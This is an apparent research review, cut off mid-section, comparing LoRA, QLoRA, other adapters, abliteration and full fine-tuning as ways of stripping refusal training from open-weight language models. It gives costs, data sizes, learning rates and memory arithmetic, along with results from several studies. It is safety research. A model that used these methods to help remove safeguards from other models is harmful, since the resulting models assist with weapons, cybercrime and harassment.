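# Can parameter-efficient fine-tuning undo safety training as fully as full fine-tuning?

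## Safety tuning, full fine-tuning and adapters

In pretraining, developers train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. A pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. Safety tuning is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

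Anyone who can train a finished model further can try to remove its safeguards. This is called a fine-tuning attack, and it can take two broad forms. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added or selected parameters, called the adapter. The most common PEFT method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is cheap. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 on the attack they describe in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*.

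If adapters such as LoRA remove less of a model's safety tuning than full fine-tuning does, the expense of full fine-tuning gives some protection to a developer who publishes the model's weights. A safety tester who can afford only LoRA would then understate the danger.

### What safety tuning changes

Safety tuning seems to change what a model does with its knowledge much more than the knowledge itself. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with versions that developers had trained further. To find where a model stores a fact, they ran the model on a true statement and a matching false one, copied a single internal state from the first run into the second, and checked whether the model's verdict moved from "false" towards "true". They repeated this for every layer and position to map where the fact is stored. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps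 before and after further training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Researchers can also often find a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with refusing, and this direction did differ between the pretrained and further-trained models. The test used simple facts (which country a city is in, which number is larger), and the further training covered much besides safety, so the result only suggests that safety tuning leaves hazardous knowledge similarly intact.

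The change in behaviour can also be concentrated at the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the output probabilities of safety-tuned Llama 2 and Gemma models with those of their pretrained versions at each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most in the first few tokens. The researchers then took the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety tuning, and forced each answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". This cut the rate of harmful output on 330 test instructions from 68.6% to 2.1%. A good part of the safety tuning in those models therefore consisted of making a refusal the likely opening.

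Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and safety tuning need not be so shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method whose effect reaches further into the answer. Between the 20th and the 100th token, its average suppression of unsafe text was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard method of training on preferred and rejected answers.

### What an attack might restore

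An attacker may be after any of three things, and it's easy to run them together.

One is willingness. The model can already produce the answer, and the attack only has to stop it refusing.

Developers may also use unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, beyond teaching it to refuse. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this by disrupting the model's internal activity when it processed hazardous material, while keeping that activity close to the original on harmless text. This training may erase the knowledge or only make it hard to reach. If traces remain, an attack might restore the knowledge with little data.

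The last is knowledge the model never had, because the developer filtered it out of the pretraining text. The attacker can't revive this knowledge and has to supply the missing material and teach it to the model. Li and colleagues already named this as a weakness of filtering.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between refusal-based and ignorance-based safeguards in *TamperBench*, a benchmark of attacks on models with public weights. The distinction matters for adapters because switching off a refusal habit is a small change in behaviour, whereas teaching a model a body of virology is a much larger task. A method with few trainable parameters could plausibly manage the first and struggle with the second, so evidence that adapters match full fine-tuning at removing refusals doesn't show that they match it at teaching knowledge.

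### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning starts from the model's existing weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them to make the training answers more probable. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment. The attacker ends up with a complete second copy of the model, in which every weight may have changed.

LoRA restricts the form that the change can take. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Take a matrix W with d rows and k columns. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave W alone and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

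W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the change can have. The constant α scales the change, and Hu and colleagues note that, with the usual optimizer, adjusting α does roughly the same thing as adjusting the learning rate. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Training changes only A and B. Afterwards, the attacker can merge the change into W, which leaves a model of the original size and speed.

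A typical matrix is 4096 by 4096 and holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, for a total of 131,072 trained parameters, or 0.78% of the number of weights in the matrix. Those parameters can still alter every entry of W, but not independently, because A condenses the 4096 incoming numbers to 16 and B spreads those 16 over the 4096 outgoing ones. Doubling the rank doubles both the number of intermediate values and the parameter count. Hu and colleagues argue that LoRA has roughly the same expressive power as full fine-tuning when r is as large as the matrix allows and every matrix has an adapter.

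An attacker using LoRA chooses which matrices get an adapter as well as the adapters' rank. The original LoRA experiments adapted only the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) later found in *QLoRA* that, for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on ordinary instruction data, LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning when only the attention matrices had adapters, but matched it when every linear layer had one.

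"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" introduced quantized LoRA, which stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision and trains a 16-bit adapter on top. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB.

Other PEFT methods put the trainable parameters elsewhere. According to *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for such methods, they all train a small set of parameters, either new or part of the original model, and freeze everything else. Li and Liang (2021) proposed prefix tuning in *Prefix-Tuning*. This method trains vectors that are placed before the input and act on the model like extra, made-up tokens. For some tasks, it was enough to train about 0.1% as many parameters as the model has. Bottleneck adapters, from Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*,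 are small new layers between the existing ones. Each layer compresses its input into a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result again. The adapters typically add 0.5% to 8% of the original parameter count.

### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Some researchers compute it by searching the output for stock refusal phrases, as Lermen and colleagues did on one of their tests. Others use a stricter standard and have a second language model judge whether each answer is harmful.

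Not refusing is a low bar. A model can agree to help and then produce nonsense. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a score that takes account of this. A grading model decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT score is

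(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Under the StrongREJECT rubric, an answer that complies and gets 3 out of 5 for specificity and 5 out of 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. A rambling answer with the lowest mark on both measures scores 0, the same as a refusal. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the rubric overstated it by 0.01. Most of those answers came from models attacked with jailbreak prompts, so the exact figures may not apply to retrained models. The version of the rubric in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes an instruction to give the higher mark when in doubt, so absolute scores may be a little high.

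The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge close to what someone would need for biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives about 25%. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they don't read a high score as proof of danger, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

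The last type of test measures general ability. Hossain and colleagues use MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge and reasoning. They count only attacks that lower a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its starting value, a cap known as a utility limit. The limit is meant to exclude models that score as very harmful but have lost most of the competence that would make their help useful. For example, when they searched for the full fine-tuning run with the highest StrongREJECT score and ignored everything else, the run they found lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

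Automatic judges can also make mistakes on broken models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train models on harmless multiple-choice questions. Some of those models then answered safety questions with a single letter, and a widely used safety classifier flagged many of these letters as unsafe. The researchers also found that a measure of refusal and a measure of harmfulness gave inconsistent results on the same models.

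### What it would mean to match full fine-tuning

"LoRA reproduces the effect of full fine-tuning" can mean at least four things:

- The two attacked models refuse equally rarely. This is the easiest claim to support and the weakest, because once both models answer nearly everything the attack success rate can't tell them apart.
- Their harmful answers are equally good, which calls for a graded measure such as StrongREJECT.
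- They keep the same general ability. Here an adapter might even come out ahead, if it disturbs the rest of the model less.
- They recover the same knowledge. The question only arises when unlearning or data filtering has made the model ignorant, and tests such as WMDP address it.

A study can find that parameter-efficient and full fine-tuning match in one sense and clearly differ in another. This probably explains much of the apparent disagreement in this literature.

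The gap between the two methods is the harmfulness reached by full fine-tuning minus that reached by PEFT, under a stated budget and utility limit. A positive gap means that full fine-tuning did more damage. Researchers can choose which runs to compare in two ways. They can give both methods the same data, number of steps and learning rate, or they can try many settings for each method, discard the runs that break the utility limit, and compare the most harmful remaining run of each.

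These can give opposite results, as the invented numbers below show. Each cell gives a StrongREJECT score followed by the share of general ability lost. The utility limit is 10%.

| Learning rate | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.80, loses 4% | 0.30, loses 1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.86, loses 25% | 0.70, loses 2% |
| 0.0002 | 0.45, loses 60% | 0.84, loses 5% |

A researcher who runs both methods at 0.00002 finds a gap of 0.80 − 0.30 = +0.50 and concludes that LoRA is a feeble attack. Now compare best runs. Only the first full fine-tuning run stays within the limit, so its best is 0.80. LoRA's best is 0.84, and the gap is −0.04. Drop the utility limit and full fine-tuning's best becomes 0.86, which turns the gap positive again, at +0.02. (Differences as small as these last two could easily be chance, and a real study would have to repeat the runs.)

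The example is realistic because the two methods usually need different learning rates. Dettmers and colleagues found that the usual settings worked poorly for both LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmless tasks, and they had to search for a fair baseline. Published safety work has the same problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point to two highly cited methods for protecting safety during LoRA training whose tests differ in the layers trained, the rank, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the harmful questions and the judge, so the difference between the two papers' scores would mean very little.

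Comparing the methods at identical settings is useful for isolating the effect of one change. The gap between their best runs is a better guide to the danger a published model poses, since an attacker has no reason to keep a setting that works badly. But this comparison depends on searching equally for good settings with each method, because a method that gets forty attempts will tend to beat one that gets five. Giving both the same budget in money favours LoRA, whose cheaper runs allow more attempts.

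## Attacks made with adapters alone

Many researchers have attacked a model with an adapter without also running full fine-tuning for comparison. They count refusals before and after the attack and check that the model still does well on ordinary tests. These experiments can't directly measure the gap between the two methods, but they show how little an attacker needs.

### Llama 2-Chat in 2023

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat extensively to refuse harmful requests. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, the company trained it on examples of safe answers, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model devoted to safety. Finally, Meta had the model generate answers with a safety reminder in the prompt and trained it to give those answers without the reminder.

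Lermen and colleagues attacked the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a LoRA adapter on a synthetic set of harmful instructions with compliant answers, using one GPU and storing the frozen weights at 8 bits. Their $200 covered generating the data and renting the GPU. They kept the dataset, the exact method and the attacked models private.

The attacked 70B model refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set. The researchers thought AdvBench was repetitive, since 24 of its instructions are slight variations on one request about bombs, so they also wrote RefusalBench, a test of 783 questions in seven categories. The original 70B model refused 744 of these (95%) and the attacked one refused 5 (0.6%). The researchers counted the attacked model's refusals in two ways, by searching automatically for refusal phrases and by having a person read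 every answer, and used the higher count.

They then added 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from the training data. With those included, the attacked model refused 1.9% of all requests, which works out to about 12 refusals among the copyright requests. The effect of training on other kinds of harmful request therefore carried over to copyright, though not completely.

The attack also reduced refusals much more than a simple jailbreak prompt did. Given that prompt, the original models still refused 35–55% of AdvBench requests, while the attacked 7B and 70B models refused none.

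The attack hardly changed general ability. The 70B model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion. The researchers also attacked Mistral's Mixtral model, using 4-bit weights, and it lost less than one percentage point on each test.

This is strong evidence that an adapter can make a model willing to answer harmful requests without damaging its ordinary skills. It's weaker evidence about how useful the harmful answers were, because the human reader was checking for refusals that the phrase search had missed, and nobody graded the answers for accuracy or detail.

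### Why an adapter fits on one GPU

Most of the appeal of adapters is the memory they save. Full fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimizer, needs about 16 bytes for every weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself, at 16-bit precision
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that small adjustments don't vanish in rounding
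- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight

For a 70-billion-parameter model, that comes to

70 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes = 1.12 × 10¹² bytes, or about 1.1 TB.

This would fill 14 GPUs with 80 GB each, before counting the intermediate results that training also has to store. (The 780 GB that Dettmers and colleagues gave for a 65-billion-parameter model works out to 12 bytes per weight, which is what remains if one leaves out the more precise copy.)

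Frozen weights need no gradient, no second copy and no running averages. At 4 bits each, 70 billion of them take up

70 × 10⁹ × 0.5 bytes = 35 × 10⁹ bytes, or 35 GB.

The adapter's parameters still take the full 16 bytes each, but there are few of them. An adapter with 200 million parameters would add 3.2 GB, for a total of about 38 GB. At 8 bits, the frozen weights alone take 70 GB, which is consistent with the 70–80 GB that Lermen and colleagues estimate for a 70B model.

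So nearly all of the memory saving comes from freezing and compressing the original weights, rather than from making the adapter small. Doubling the rank in this example would add 3.2 GB. An attacker who is short of memory has to avoid full fine-tuning, but has little reason to use a tiny adapter.

An attacker can get 1.1 TB of GPU memory by renting two servers with eight large GPUs each, so for a model of this size the barrier is mostly the price and the extra engineering.

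### Llama 3 in minutes

The price of an adapter attack soon fell much further. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, used quantized LoRA (QLoRA) to remove the safety tuning from Llama 3 8B in 5 minutes on one GPU, for less than $0.50. The 70B model took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. The 8B attack also ran on a free online service in half an hour. The resulting adapter is a file of under 100 MB that anyone can attach to their own copy of the model without repeating the training.

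Volkov compared QLoRA with two methods that need even less compute. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) leaves the weights alone and learns a small correction to the model's internal activity at chosen positions in the text. It trains 10 to 30 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The other method, often called "abliteration", needs no training. It estimates the model's refusal direction by comparing its internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions, then removes that direction. Volkov puts the time for these methods at one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B model.

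The table below shows the results for Llama 3 70B, in percentages. The rows for harmful categories show attack success rates on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The last two rows show ability scores on condensed versions of MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

| Test | Original | QLoRA | ReFT | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 7.1 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
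| Cybercrime | 38.8 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 98.5 |
| Harassment | 8.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| General harm | 9.1 | 90.9 | 77.3 | 90.9 |
| Illegal activity | 6.2 | 96.9 | 95.4 | 87.7 |
| Misinformation | 40.0 | 93.9 | 78.5 | 96.9 |
| Copyright | 33.0 | 32.0 | 1.0 | 38.0 |
| MMLU | 72.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 72.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.6 | 87.0 | 83.8 | 92.5 |

QLoRA did at least as well as ReFT in every harmful category here, so training far fewer parameters may have made ReFT's attack less effective. But the order was less clear on the 8B model, where ReFT beat QLoRA on cybercrime (92.5% to 86.6%) and general harm (90.9% to 86.4%).

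All three methods appear to fail in the copyright row because of how HarmBench scores it. A copyright request counts as a success only if the model correctly reproduces the protected text, whereas in the other categories the model only has to attempt the harmful task. Reproducing the text depends on whether the model has memorised it, so making the model willing to comply doesn't help much.

Volkov describes the loss of ability as minimal, which is fair for most of the tests but less so for mathematics. QLoRA lowered the 8B model's GSM8K score from 76.0% to 67.6%, a relative drop of 11%. That would exceed the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues set for MMLU-Pro in TamperBench, if the same limit applied to GSM8K. Condensed tests are noisy, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance, but a claim that adapters preserve ability should rest on more than multiple-choice knowledge questions.

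Volkov writes that the GPU time needed to remove safety tuning fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024, and credits better algorithms. The 2022 figure is for a 65B model, extrapolated from an ordinary instruction-tuning run on a 7B model. The 2024 figure is for Llama 3 8B, which has a similar MMLU score to the older 65B model at about an eighth of the size. Some of the reduction therefore comes from capable models getting smaller.

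### Newer attacks with less data

Volkov trained on roughly 5,000 question-and-answer pairs or more, but later work suggests an attacker needs far fewer. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on ten harmful examples gave attack success rates above 70% on Gemma-2-2B and between 72% and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 94–96% for standard LoRA on a Llama and a Qwen model when 5% of the training examples were harmful.

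Even harmless data can have this effect. *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports results for seven models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, trained with LoRA on 5 to 200 harmless examples. Before training, six of the models complied with at most 30% of harmful requests, and the seventh, a Mistral model, complied with 84%. After training on ten harmless examples, every model complied with at least 94%.

But training on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, standard LoRA training on such data raised the refusal rate of a 3B Llama model from 82% to 95%. We can safely conclude that a LoRA attack needs little data, but the effect of harmless data depends heavily on which data is used and how the model is trained.

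Outside researchers have also attacked gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released with public weights in 2025. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), a paper mainly about a defence, describes attacks on it with rank-8 LoRA adapters. An adapter on a single layer undid the model's safeguards in as few as 70 training steps. So the weakness isn't confined to the chat models of 2023 and 2024. It isn't confined to small models either, and Hossain and colleagues have since run TamperBench attacks on 32B and 70B models.

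### Modified models in public

Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anyone can modify the model and pass it on. Several groups have tried to count the modified versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but their totals differ widely because they count different things.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 "uncensored" models. They trained a classifier on a small labelled set to infer the status of other models from their descriptions, parent models and training data. The total counts all models without working safeguards, including those such as GPT-J and Mistral-7B-v0.1 that had none to remove, and compressed copies of other uncensored models. It therefore overstates the number of successful attacks. When the researchers put 55 harmful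 prompts to a sample of models, the uncensored ones answered 69% of the time and the ordinary ones 23%.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 repositories through a keyword search. The keywords included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone removed a safeguard. The 20 modified models tested complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. These percentages are best treated as approximate, because the figure for modified models was 74.1% in the preprint and Sokhansanj (2026) later published a two-page notice on the article.

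10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) comes closest to counting separate attacks. It distinguishes models whose makers removed the safeguards from copies that other people compressed and uploaded again. It counts 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies between January 2024 and early March 2026. A language model sorted them, and nobody checked its accuracy against human labels.

These totals don't show how many people used LoRA. Lin and colleagues put all training on uncensored data into one category, whether it changed every weight or only an adapter. In the 10a Labs data, 21% of the originals have no information about the technique.

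The data show that many people have stopped training altogether. In November 2025, a free tool appeared that removes the refusal direction with a single command, and 10a Labs found that it accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. About 89 originals appeared each month before the tool's release, and about 338 each month after it. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites research by NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, which found that models made by direction removal now outnumber those made by other methods on Hugging Face.

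*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that versions with refusals removed were already public for nine of the ten base models in the study. Someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse can often download one without paying for full fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Lermen and colleagues had urged developers to test what fine-tuning could do to a model before releasing its weights. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss-20b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, rather than one with only $2.50 and an hour to spend.

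One attack used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The first stage rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

They then tried to make the model more dangerous. For biology, they trained it on specialist data and gave it access to a web browser during training. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking-competition problems. They mainly compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

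The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models were about level on average. The retrained model scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model hadn't reached "High" in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

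Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. The original model had scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. In cybersecurity, where it had never refused, the extra training achieved little. Making the model willing to answer therefore accounted for much of the improvement and took few resources, while the attempt to add ability took more and had a modest effect. The researchers acknowledge that further pretraining, for example on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might have added more ability than reinforcement learning did.

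This study can't be counted as evidence about either adapters or full fine-tuning, because Wallace and colleagues chose to share only high-level details of the training. They also compared their attacked model with other models rather than comparing ways of training it.

### How much better full fine-tuning could have done

Because compliance cannot exceed 100%, some of these results limit how much better full fine-tuning could have done, even without a full fine-tuning run for comparison. The adapter of Lermen and colleagues reached 99.4% on RefusalBench, so full fine-tuning could have beaten it by at most 0.6 percentage points on that test. Volkov's QLoRA attack reached 100% on cybercrime requests to Llama 3 70B, so full fine-tuning could not have beaten it there.

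Other adapter attacks leave more room for full fine-tuning to do better. QLoRA reached 86.6% on cybercrime with the 8B model, so full fine-tuning could add at most 13.4 points. The ten-example attack on Qwen2.5-7B leaves between 21 and 28 points, and full fine-tuning on the same ten examples might have made up that difference or done worse than the adapter.

The ceilings apply only to the models' willingness to answer harmful requests, though. Neither of the two Llama studies graded the quality of the harmful answers or tested whether an adapter could restore knowledge that a developer had removed.

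One successful adapter is enough to show that adapters can remove a model's refusals, and there are now many. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of what adapters can't do, because the attacker may just have chosen a poor learning rate or stopped training too early.

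## Side-by-side comparisons at fixed settings

Measuring the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning requires training the same model on the same data with both methods. At least four papers make this comparison, though none focuses on it. They mostly study a defence or a broader risk and include a second method as a check, so they cover few settings. The model and data are held fixed, but the learning rate, batch size or length of training often differs.

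### Llama 2 and three kinds of adapter

The earliest comparison comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on three datasets:

- 100 harmful requests with compliant answers
- 10 examples that gave the model an obedient persona, with no explicitly harmful text
- Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, from which they had removed safety-related examples to leave about 50,000

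They then gave each trained model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 means the answer fully carries out the request. The table shows the percentage of answers rated 5. LLaMA-Adapter, like prefix tuning, trains extra vectors that the model processes alongside its input.

| Training data | Before training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LLaMA-Adapter | Prefix tuning |
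|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 42.4 |
| 10 persona examples | 0.0 | 72.1 | 67.3 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 24.8 |

With 100 harmful examples, LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by two answers out of 330. With the persona examples, full fine-tuning was ahead by 16 answers. The other two adapters did much worse on both, and prefix tuning on the persona examples had almost no effect. So a result for LoRA may not hold for other parameter-efficient methods.

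These two attacks weren't run at fixed settings. Qi and colleagues searched for the best settings for each adapter, and for LoRA they chose a learning rate of 0.001, 20 times the 0.00005 they used for full fine-tuning. They also trained LoRA for more passes through the data (10 instead of 5 on the harmful examples, and 20 instead of 5 on the persona examples). This is closer to a comparison of best runs, but without a utility limit, because the paper reports general-ability scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo, not for the attacked Llama models.

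In the Alpaca row, LoRA appears to do more damage than full fine-tuning. However, the researchers used the recommended settings for each method, which differ in batch size, the number of examples averaged for each adjustment to the model. Full fine-tuning used batches of 128 and LoRA used batches of 16, so one pass through 50,000 examples gave full fine-tuning about 390 adjustments and LoRA about 3,100.

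In another run in the paper, full fine-tuning on Alpaca with a batch size of 16 produced answers with the highest harmfulness rating 23.6% of the time, close to LoRA's 25.2%, and the average rating was 2.18 for both methods. When Qi and colleagues also raised the learning rate of full fine-tuning from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the share of answers with the highest rating rose to 46.4%. Depending on the batch size and learning rate, then, full fine-tuning on this dataset did clearly less damage than LoRA, about the same, or almost twice as much.

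### One learning rate for both methods

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a defence that alters a LoRA update after training to restore the model's refusals. To create undefended models for comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, following the setup of Qi and colleagues. They used the same learning rate (0.00005), batch size and number of passes for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

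Their adapter was small, with rank 8 on only two of the attention matrices in each layer. The model has 32 layers and these matrices are 4096 by 4096, so the number of trained parameters was

32 × 2 × 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 4,194,304,

or about 0.06% of the model.

| Measure | Original model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 3.03 | 95.45 | 95.76 |
| Average harmfulness (1 to 5) | 1.058 | 4.71 | 4.66 |
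| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 6.31 | 4.325 | 4.54 |

Out of 330 instructions, these success rates correspond to 316 answers without a refusal phrase for the LoRA model and 315 for the fully fine-tuned model. The order reverses for the same two models on GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, where the fully fine-tuned model scores 0.05 higher. The paper's text gives this difference as 0.1, but its tables don't support that.

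Both attacks lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, which grades answers to open-ended questions. The score fell by 28% with LoRA and by 31% with full fine-tuning. If TamperBench's 10% utility limit applied to MT-Bench, neither attack would count as successful. Lermen and colleagues saw no such loss when they attacked Llama 2 with an adapter, but they tested multiple-choice knowledge and text completion, which may not detect a decline in the quality of longer answers.

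This is the cleanest comparison, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning with a tiny adapter and no increase in the learning rate. But Hsu and colleagues found that removing Llama-3-8B-Instruct's safety tuning with LoRA took a larger learning rate. When they raised it to 0.001, the attack success rate reached 94.85%. They didn't report results for full fine-tuning on Llama 3.

### Where LoRA did more damage

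In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) studied models that take images as well as text. LLaVA-v1.5's developers connected an image encoder to Vicuna, a text-only chat model, and trained Vicuna further on conversations about images. This training unintentionally weakened the model's refusals.

The researchers looked for a cause in the training data, where a safety classifier flagged 247 samples as unsafe, including sexual material and jailbreak prompts. They removed these samples and retrained the models by both methods. The table gives attack success rates for text-only requests, in percent. Requests in the "jailbreak" rows also include an instruction to begin the answer agreeably. XSTest here means only the 200 unsafe questions in that test, which also contains harmless questions with similar wording.

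| Model and test | Vicuna | Full | LoRA | Full, cleaned data | LoRA, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain requests | 3.28 | 6.45 | 10.62 | 5.77 | 5.96 |
| 7B, jailbreak | 69.42 | 78.27 | 82.31 | 73.27 | 75.96 |
| 7B, XSTest | 9.50 | 26.50 | 31.00 | 22.50 | 21.50 |
| 13B, plain requests | 0.38 | 2.12 | 4.42 | 1.73 | 0.96 |
| 13B, jailbreak | 49.81 | 74.23 | 82.69 | 63.46 | 63.27 |
| 13B, XSTest | 5.50 | 10.00 | 14.50 | 6.50 | 10.50 |

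On the original data, LoRA had the higher success rate in all six rows, by an average of 4.7 percentage points. On the cleaned data, its average lead was 0.8 points, and each method led in half the rows. LoRA still led by 4 points on XSTest with the 13B model and by 2.7 points on the jailbreak test with the 7B model.

Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA picks up the few harmful samples more readily because it is better at learning from a small dataset, even though it might be expected to forget less of the safety tuning because it modifies fewer parameters. If they are right, removing those samples should help the LoRA models more than the fully fine-tuned ones, and it did in every row. The largest drop was on the jailbreak test with the 13B model, where LoRA's score fell by 19.4 points and full fine-tuning's by 10.8.

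That is decent evidence that the harmful samples had more effect on these LoRA models, but not that LoRA in general learns faster from few examples. A relatively high learning rate for the adapter would produce the same pattern, and so might a smaller batch size, as the Alpaca results show. A better test would vary the learning rate of both methods and also remove 247 harmless samples at random to check how much that changes the scores.

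The results on Llama 2 are some evidence against the general explanation that LoRA naturally learns faster from small datasets. If it did, it should have outperformed full fine-tuning on the ten persona examples, especially with 20 times the learning rate and four times as many passes, but it did slightly worse. On the 100 harmful examples at a shared learning rate, the methods tied, although both scored close to the maximum, which could hide a difference in learning speed. Neither experiment mixed a few harmful samples into a large harmless dataset, so the explanation could still hold for mixed data like LLaVA's.

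### Two training signals on Qwen2.5

All the comparisons so far used supervised fine-tuning. The attacker supplies a question q and a written answer a, and training lowers

−log p(a | q) = −Σ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where aₜ is the answer's token number t. Every token is a target. The model therefore learns the wording, length and quality of the supplied answers along with the willingness to give them, and poor answers can make it worse at other things.

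Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, compared this with reinforcement learning, in which the attacker supplies questions but no answers. The model writes several answers of its own to each question, and a separate reward model scores each one for harmfulness. The researchers mainly used an algorithm called GRPO, with four answers per question. It converts each score R into an "advantage":

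advantage = (R − mean of the four scores) / standard deviation of the four scores

Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the advantages are −0.78, −0.47, −0.47 and +1.72. Training makes the last answer more likely and the others less likely, and every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. If all four answers got the same score, the model would learn nothing from that question. A small penalty also limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour.

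Training selects among the model's own answers, so the model doesn't have to imitate anyone else's style. But it can learn to score well on the reward model without being truly harmful, so Feng and colleagues judged the results with different models.

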